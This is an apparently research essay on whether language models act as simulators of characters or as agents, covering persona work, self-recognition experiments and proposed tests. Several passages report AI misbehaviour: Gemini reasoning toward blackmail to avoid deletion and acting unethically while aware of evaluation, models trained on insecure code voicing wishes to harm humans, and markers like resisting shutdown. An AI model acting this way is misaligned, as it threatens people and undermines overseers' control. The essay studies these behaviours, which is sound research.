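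They add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the user asks the model to think of an object without naming it. The model doesn't choose an object, and each of its answers only rules some out. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits every earlier answer. Similarly, a request for a villain leaves many villains possible, and the duke's first sentences rule out most of them. The hidden-author formula describes this process if the possible authors are characters.

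Post-trained models would probably name the same object more often than base models, since G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models concentrate on fewer topics. A strong preference would be enough to explain this, as it would for the topics. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models. They consider it unclear how well the account holds after reinforcement learning, and think the distinction between the network and its characters may start to break down.

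### What post-training changes

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to post-trained models. They compare the network to an author and argue that post-training refines the author's idea of one character, the Assistant. They think it is reasonable to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as readers do with characters in a story, but are more cautious about ascribing beliefs and goals to the network.

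If Marks and colleagues are right, training a model to give a certain reply to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. In unrelated conversations, the models then expressed a desire to harm humans. Training on nearly the same data didn't have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which makes the child a good actor rather than a bully. By the same reasoning, rewarding the model for the duke's speech should teach it that the Assistant can write villains.

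The result also has a simpler explanation. A model trained only on explicit requests for insecure code may learn to write it when a prompt requests it, and the unrelated conversations contained no such request. This would keep the effect from spreading to those conversations even if the network had no representation of a character. Under either explanation, what the model learns from a text depends on whether someone asked for it.

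Separating the network from its characters also helps to explain errors. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. A user can check by asking the Assistant for the boiling point outside the story. If the Assistant answers 100°C, the mistake is the character's. If it answers 50°C, the network probably lacks the fact. As another check, Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating the reply several times. Invented answers vary between attempts, while a false fact stored in the weights produces much the same answer each time.

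### The Assistant's place among 275 roles

If the Assistant were just one of many characters, its internal states should lie among those of the others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, with five different instructions for each role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal states over the answers that expressed the role well enough, then looked for the directions along which the roles differ most.

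In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of this direction, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the next nine. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant's average state and the average over the roles.

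The axis partly predates post-training. Running the same answers through the base version of Gemma gave nearly identical main directions. Lu and colleagues also pushed the states of two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis. The models then more often completed sentences like "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. Post-training thus seems to build the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the network already represents, and to add the information that the Assistant is an AI.

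The axis could partly measure style, since theatrical roles produce theatrical prose, but another of their experiments suggests that style isn't the whole explanation. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After they pushed it moderately away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Both replies are in plain prose, but the push replaced the Assistant doing a job with a different character.

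The duke's speech may fall between these two cases. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant while they helped with writing, but requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved them furthest from it. A model's position depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position, so a practical request after the speech should move the model back toward the Assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to the Assistant only loosely.

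### Confidence when the persona changes

In G. and Lindsey's comparison of five chat models, each model had the lowest entropy when predicting its own answers. To find out whether this depends on the Assistant character, they repeated the comparison with all five models told to be a pirate, and again with all five told to be a scientist. Each model's entropy was still lowest on its own text. So the effect doesn't require the default character, and a model keeps some habits of its own even when it writes as a pirate.

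They then varied the persona within one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote texts under each of eight personas and read every text under all eight. Entropy was lower when it read a text under the same persona it had used to write it, and lowest when that persona was the default Assistant. The pattern was much weaker in the base version of Llama.

A faithful predictor would also be more confident when the personas match, because "You are a pirate" identifies the author. The extra confidence for the default Assistant is harder to interpret. G. and Lindsey suggest familiarity as one cause, since post-training gives the Assistant's text the most weight. But the Assistant may also write more predictable prose than a pirate does. Measuring another model's entropy on the same texts would test this.

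### Who claims the pirate's summary

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. asked whether a model's persona also affects which texts it claims to have written. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then judged the summaries as each persona and as the unmodified Assistant, for a total of 23 judges. The summary appeared in the user's message, and the model answered "Me" or "Someone else". The resulting matrix gives the probability of "Me" for each pair of writer and judge.

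| Persona that wrote the summary | Persona that judged it | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian | Default Assistant | 0.89 |
| Pirate | Default Assistant | 0.05 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.97 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.30 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.96 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.18 |

(The two values for the default Assistant come from a preliminary test with ten personas.)

The same weights produced all of these summaries. If "me" means the weights, the right answer is always "Me", and the Assistant is almost always wrong about the pirate. If "me" means the character, the Assistant is right about the pirate and wrong about the librarian. The question doesn't specify which, but the answers follow character and style much more closely than they follow the weights.

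The Assistant also gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries at ordinary temperatures, and a similar probability for summaries by the base version of Llama, which has different weights. It gave "Me" a probability near zero for human summaries. So the model seems to label text as its own if it could have written it as the Assistant, whether or not it did.

Each persona was more likely than any other to claim the summaries it had written, with an average probability of 0.78. Personas with a fairly plain style, such as the Assistant, librarian, professor and robot, also tended to claim one another's text, as did those with a distinctive style, such as the pirate, dragon, poet and wizard. Claims between the two groups were rare. Within the distinctive group, claims were often one-sided, as the last four rows of the table show. Similarity alone can't explain this, because the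 similarity between two styles is the same in both directions.

### Measuring text against the Assistant

To explain the Assistant's answers, G. used the entropy gap. Let H_e(text_g) be the model's average entropy when it reads persona g's summary while acting as persona e. For a writer p, the gap is

ΔH_p = H_Asst(text_p) − H_p(text_p)

If the model's entropy on a pirate's summary is 1.5 nats as the Assistant and 0.9 nats as the pirate, the gap is 0.6 nats. Across the 22 writers, the Assistant claimed a text as its own less often when the gap was larger (r = −0.81). The distance between the two personas' internal states predicted these claims about equally well (r = −0.88 in one section of the paper and −0.83 in another).

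The obvious extension to other judges is to compare the judge's entropy with the writer's. This worked for judges close to the Assistant, such as the professor and the librarian, but failed for the distinctive ones. The distinctive judges' claims depended more on H_Asst(text_g) − H_e(text_g), which leaves out the real writer's entropy and measures how much more confident the model is as the judging persona than as the Assistant.

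G. interprets this as a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable a text is under two hypotheses. Here, the hypotheses are that the judging persona wrote the text and that someone else did. The result depends on who "someone else" is. The next table uses invented values for a dragon's 30-token summary. The average log-probability per token is −1.0 if the model reads it in the dragon's persona, −1.4 in the pirate's and −2.0 in the Assistant's.

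| Alternative to "the pirate wrote it" | Pirate's advantage per token | Advantage over 30 tokens | Answer as the pirate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dragon wrote it | −0.4 nats | −12 nats | "Someone else" |
| The Assistant wrote it | +0.6 nats | +18 nats | "Me" |

If the model always used the Assistant as the alternative, it would claim the dragon's summary as its own while acting as the pirate, because it would predict the summary better as the pirate than as the Assistant. The test can also be one-sided, since the model acting as the dragon would reject the pirate's text if it predicted that text hardly better as the dragon than as the Assistant.

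G. tried 22 other personas as the alternative in place of the Assistant. The Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but between 15th and 22nd for judges similar to it. The base version of Llama did little better for those similar judges, ranking 11th to 19th. The result therefore holds only for distinctive personas, and none of the candidates G. tried serves as a comparable alternative for the Assistant's own judgements.

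An outside predictor might also use something like the Assistant as the alternative. Nothing in the question suggests that a dragon could have written the summary, and most one-sentence summaries in a chat with an AI come from an assistant. The model could therefore be using the Assistant as the reference because it is the most likely other writer, not because the model identifies with it. One test would be to tell the model that the other candidate is a dragon. If the model then compared the text with what a dragon would write, the Assistant would only have been its default guess.

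The formulas also use entropy, while a likelihood ratio is computed from the probability of the words that actually appear. G. computed likelihood ratios for each persona's own text and found that they increase with the persona's distance from the Assistant (r = +0.73). But the evidence for the one-sided cases between distinctive personas is based on entropy.

G. calls the likelihood-ratio reading speculative. All the results come from one model and one kind of text, and the results in the matrix are correlations. For judges left out of the fitting, predicted and actual claims correlated at only 0.47. G. suggests that the Assistant is available as a reference because each persona's internal state equals the Assistant's state plus a difference, which the model could subtract. But the same arithmetic works with any persona as the starting point, so it doesn't by itself explain why the Assistant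 would be the reference.

One experiment did change the model's internal states. G. pushed them along a direction associated with entropy in the first 29 layers while Llama, as the Assistant, judged whether it had written summaries that were either its own or human. A strong push towards low entropy over the whole prompt made the model claim almost every summary, and the opposite push made it deny almost every one. When G. pushed only the states on the summary itself, a strong push in either direction made the model deny its own text. If the model claimed whatever summary it found predictable, pushing those states towards low entropy should have increased its claims. G. proposes that the signal is a running average built up over the text before the summary, which is more complicated than a comparison of two likelihoods.

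### Sincere and performative assertion

Developers need a rule that separates an assistant's own claims from the words it writes for a character, because otherwise an assistant that must not lie couldn't write a character's false denial. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both parties know isn't a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Claude's duty not to state falsehoods covers only sincere assertions. Persuasive essays, lists of counterarguments and roles that a user has asked for are performative.

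The duke's "I never touched the king's cup" is therefore not a lie by Claude. But Claude still wrote the speech, and Anthropic applies separate rules on avoiding harm to the essays, code and other texts that Claude writes. On this view, the Assistant is responsible for writing the line even though the duke is the one asserting it.

The line is performative because both sides know it is fiction, and that can change in the middle of a conversation. The duke can say yes if the user asks him whether he is a man of flesh and blood, but if the user sincerely wants to know whether a human is writing, Claude must not claim to be one, even if a business has told it to keep to a persona. Anthropic gives the example of a company that presents Claude as "Aria from TechCorp". Claude may use Aria's name and personality and may decline to say which model Aria is built on, but it may not directly deny being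 Claude. So "you" and "I" can refer to the character in one message and to the Assistant in the next, with the same turn markers around both.

Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so a good predictor of Claude's replies should learn this distinction too. It should predict that the duke will keep denying the murder until the story ends, and that his false statements won't affect how the Assistant answers sincere questions.

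An experimenter could test whether models separate the two speakers in this way by placing "Water boils at 50°C" in the assistant's turn, once as the duke's line and once as the Assistant's own answer. The user would then ask for the boiling point of water. Tsui found that models often fail to correct errors in their own turn. If they repeated the duke's error as often as the Assistant's, they would be responding mainly to the error's presence in the assistant's turn. If they repeated the duke's error less often, they would be taking into account who had spoken, as an informed outside predictor would.

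## Whether a difference points to an agent, and how to test it

The argument from self-recognition to agency starts from the premise that a simulator continues whatever the text implies and has no identity of its own. It should therefore treat a passage the same way whoever wrote it. On this reasoning, a model that treats its own text differently is not a mere simulator and is probably an agent.

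The first step fails because a faithful predictor takes the author into account, including when the author is the predictor itself. The last step fails because the model may instead be overreacting to statements about authorship, or may have had extra training on the assistant's turn, and neither requires goals.

Finding no difference wouldn't rule out an agent either. A chess program chooses moves for their effect on the game, but it can do this from the current position without a record of who made the earlier moves.

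### Markers of agentic behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues list 17 markers of agentic behaviour that researchers could test for by questioning a model, but recognising one's own writing isn't among them. Eight markers concern aims that would help with almost any other goal, such as staying in operation or acquiring money. The other nine mostly concern whether a model takes into account things beyond its present answer, such as later benefits or copies of itself.

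| Marker | What the researcher tells or asks the model | Answer that suggests an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | What would it do if humans wanted to shut it down? | It would try to prevent this |
| Long time horizon | An unhelpful answer now will lead to much more help later | It gives the unhelpful answer |
| Inflated self-rating | Its own output will determine how good that output is | It rates a poor answer too highly |
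| Self-fulfilling prophecy | People will try to do whatever it predicts. Which experiment will they run next? | It predicts a simple experiment, whose result is easy to foresee |

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to find out whether models remain predictors after training on human preferences. If they do, this training only changes what they predict, as a prompt can. A large rise in the markers after such training would be some evidence that they don't remain predictors. But the markers also rise when a prompt leads a pure predictor to predict an agent. For example, a predictor asked to continue an ambitious politician's diary will write that the politician wants money and influence.

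*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* discusses a possible example, in which researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro contrived scenarios. Its written reasoning often showed that it had noticed they were artificial. Even when it concluded that someone was evaluating it, it behaved unethically about 25% of the time. In one scenario, an AI about to be deleted had material for blackmail, and Gemini's reasoning included the sentence "This perfectly fits the scenario." The essay suggests that Gemini was continuing the story in the most coherent way and had no stable preference for survival. This is plausible, but a model with a weak preference for survival that depends on the situation could behave the same way.

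Comparing a model with people helps a little. If a post-trained model resists shutdown much more than people do when asked equivalent questions, it probably isn't just predicting an ordinary person. It could still be predicting someone unusually ambitious, or an AI from a novel.

These tests also can't rule out deception, because a model hiding its goals could give whatever answers avoid suspicion. Hubinger and colleagues recommend the markers only for finding early signs of deception. They also intend the questions for models that haven't been trained on them outside pretraining, since developers could train a model to give almost any answer. The list has been public since January 2023, so later models may have been trained on it.

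One proposed experiment would help show where the markers come from. Researchers would train separate copies of a model with the usual reward for helpfulness, with that reward reversed, and with random rewards. If the markers increased in all three cases, the cause would be the process of training on rewards rather than what the developers chose to reward.

Behavioural tests can also miss a goal that a model isn't able to achieve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent that had to reach a goal in grids that varied in size and number of obstacles. Its behaviour depended on the grid's difficulty and on irrelevant cues that resembled goals, but it was robust to changes that didn't affect difficulty. An agent that gets lost in a large grid may be pursuing its goal just as consistently as in a small one. The researchers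 therefore also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal states. This avoids relying on the model's answers, but finding such information doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Why an acting system needs to recognise its own words

G. and Lindsey argue that recognising its own words helps a system that acts but not a passive predictor. A system that acts has to avoid mistaking its own guesses for evidence, as in the example of the prize and the two boxes, while a model in pretraining never encounters the effects of its output.

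They also suggest that a model could benefit from making its predictions sharper while it is acting, because this would reduce the noise that random sampling adds. If a plan has 20 steps and each sampled step has a 5% chance of ruining it, the plan succeeds about 36% of the time. Reducing the risk to 1% per step through sharper predictions would raise the success rate to about 82%.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* argues that a concept of self may tend to develop in any system that influences its environment, because the system has to work out which events its own actions caused.

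Animals provide some support for this. Li and colleagues note that nearly all animals mark their own signals through a mechanism called corollary discharge. A singing cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps, and people can't tickle themselves. Acting seems to create a need for such a mark, but the mark doesn't imply elaborate goals. Crickets have it, and most species that have it fail to recognise themselves in a mirror.

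The results for OLMo-3 fit the argument only partly. The model became more confident on its own text after training on replies it hadn't written, before any training on the results of its own attempts. G. and Lindsey leave open whether a model's practice on its own output could produce a different kind of recognition.

Even if the argument is right, it only gives a reason to expect self-recognition in acting systems. How strongly self-recognition suggests that a system acts depends on how common it is among mere predictors. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of acting systems and 75% of predictors treat their own text differently. Finding a difference then multiplies the odds that a model acts by only 1.2. Now suppose that 60% of acting systems and 10% of predictors show a larger difference than an informed outsider would. Finding this larger difference multiplies the odds by 6. An experiment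 should therefore measure how much the model's difference exceeds the outsider's.

### An experiment that crosses origin, role and label

To measure the excess, researchers could collect answers to the same questions from the model under study, M, and from another model, R. They would split each answer into a passage and its continuation, run M on both parts, and record the average log-probability per token that M assigns to the continuation.

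Each text's continuation is fixed, so the scored words stay the same when the role or label changes. Entropy would show only how confident M's predictions are, while the log-probability also shows whether that confidence makes them better.

| What varies | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Origin | M or R wrote the passage and its continuation |
| Role | The text is in the assistant's turn or in the user's message |
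| Label | The text is by "you", by "another model", by "a person", or has no stated author |

This gives 16 conditions, or 24 if the researchers add answers written by people. Role has to vary separately from the label because the two can have very different effects. Khullar and colleagues found that placing an action in the assistant's turn changed ratings much more than stating who had written it. The passage and its continuation must be in the same turn so that both appear to have the same writer. The label would come first, in a system message of the same length in every condition. The rest of that message must stay the same because "you" can refer to a persona, and G. found that claims of authorship change with the persona.

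The following numbers are invented log-probabilities, in nats per token, for text in the user's message. Values closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Writer of the text | Label "you" | Label "another model" | Gain from "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | −0.80 | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| R | −1.40 | −1.42 | 0.02 |

M predicts its own text better than R's under either label, which could be due to familiarity alone. The label "you" improves M's predictions of its own text by 0.10 nats, but it also improves M's predictions of R's text by 0.02 nats, even though the label is false there. So some of the gain must have a cause other than the label being true. For example, the word "you" may make the prompt look more like an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two gains is 0.08 nats.

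That 0.08 is not yet evidence that M treats its own text specially. The label "you" is true of M's text and false of R's, so any predictor that knows how M writes should benefit more from an equivalent label on M's text. The researchers therefore train an outside predictor, N, on M's writing, much as Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict another. N reads the same texts under the labels "M wrote this" and "another model wrote this", and its difference of differences is 0.07. Only the remaining 0.01 nats per token is specific to how M treats itself.

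Over a 50-token continuation, a difference of 0.08 nats per token makes the text about 55 times as probable, while a difference of 0.01 makes it 1.6 times as probable.

An excess this small would be hard to detect. If its standard deviation across passages were 0.1 nats, 75 passages would give a standard error of 0.012 nats, larger than the excess itself. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 800 independent passages. Variants of one passage aren't independent. Li and colleagues' 75 held-out texts were five variants of each of 15 templates, so they computed their uncertainty by resampling the templates.

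### Controls

The conclusion depends on how well N has learned to predict M's text. If N had too little training and its difference of differences were only 0.03, M's treatment of itself would seem to account for 0.05. The researchers should train N until its difference of differences stops rising, and check that N predicts new text by M about as well as M does.

N should also closely resemble M, because models tend to predict similar models better. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* compared 21 open models' answers about the grammar of paired sentences with the probabilities that the same model and other models gave those sentences. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a model that differed from it only in this way. The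 best choice for N might therefore be a copy of M trained in the same way from a different random start, and then trained on M's replies.

Singh and colleagues describe a stricter standard, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2025, that M must do better than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of compute or less. Beating one particular N wouldn't be enough if a simple classifier could supply the same information.

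To test whether M overreacts to authorship labels in general, the researchers would train M on text by another model, T, until M predicted T's text as well as its own. They would then repeat the experiment with the labels "T wrote this" and "another model wrote this". If M's difference of differences again exceeded an outsider's by 0.01, the excess wouldn't be specific to labels about M's own authorship.

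Researchers could also give M's own writing a code name, such as "Writer 7", and teach M to associate the style with that name without revealing that the style is its own. The network and its information would then be the same whether text was attributed to "Writer 7" or to "you", and only the claim about identity would differ. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) makes a similar comparison in a test of whether models can judge the temperature at which a sentence was sampled. The same model judges a sentence it has just written and, as an outsider, judges a sentence from only the prompt and the sentence itself.

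The ordinary-word control that Li and colleagues used would also help here. If changing an ordinary word in the system message often produced differences of 0.01, the excess in the example would not be evidence of an agent.

M's and R's passages should also match in length, quality and style. Close matches should be possible, since Desai and colleagues observe that models' writing has converged, which makes it harder to tell which model wrote a text. If N can't tell the two writers apart by their passages or their continuations, its difference of differences should be close to zero. A clear difference in M would then show that M can detect something about its own text that N can't.

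Finally, the researchers should repeat the experiment on base and post-trained versions of M, with each version reading text it wrote itself. Laubrock used the same plain prompt, without a chat template, for both kinds of model. He also excluded conditions in which a model gave less than 30% of its probability to the two permitted answers. The researchers could run a similar check by asking M who wrote the passage and excluding conditions in which its answer does not reflect the label. Li and colleagues suggest comparing a model before and after it is trained to act through software tools, which would test whether learning to act produces the excess.

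### What each result would support

| Result after the controls | What it would support |
|---|---|
| M and N have the same difference of differences | M predicts itself as it would any other author it knows, as the simulator view expects |
| M exceeds N for "you" and also for the third party | M overreacts to author labels in general |
| M exceeds N only when the text is in the assistant's turn, whatever the origin and label | M responds to the role, perhaps because of unequal training |
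| M exceeds N only for "you" on its own text, and the excess grows as M learns to act | M treats its own text specially, as the argument about acting systems predicts |
| Labels help N but not M | M doesn't use the information, which favours neither view |

The first result would not rule out an agent, since an outsider with enough information can also predict what an agent will write. The fourth result would be evidence against a pure simulator, but it would not prove that M is an agent, because M could have learned to treat its own text differently without choosing its words for their effects.

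*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that a system can be both a predictor and an agent. It defines a goal as an outcome that a system expects and that depends on the system's own actions. For someone about to drink a glass of water, "I will be hydrated" is a goal, while "the sun will rise" is not. By this definition, a system that only predicts can have goals.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The definition doesn't mention recognising one's own actions. It leads to a more direct test, which is to change the effect of a model's output and see whether the output changes. Hubinger and colleagues' test for self-fulfilling prophecies comes close to this, because it repeats the question after telling the model that people will ignore its prediction.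 A preference for simple experiments that disappeared in the second version would suggest that the model had chosen its answer for its effect. But a predictor could produce the same change by imitating a strategic forecaster, since the prompt describes the situation in both versions.

A better test would change the actual effects of the model's actions without mentioning those effects. Researchers could train two copies of M with rewards, each in its own simulated company. Emails to customers would arrive in the first company, but a filter would delete them in the second, so only phone calls would work there. If the first copy learned to write emails and the second to make calls, the difference would come from the effects of their actions. Pretraining on a fixed body of text would produce no such difference.

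But the two copies adapt during training, so this wouldn't show whether a model adapts after training, when its weights are fixed. To test that, the researchers would have to switch the filter on partway through a conversation, with the results as the model's only evidence that its emails no longer arrive.
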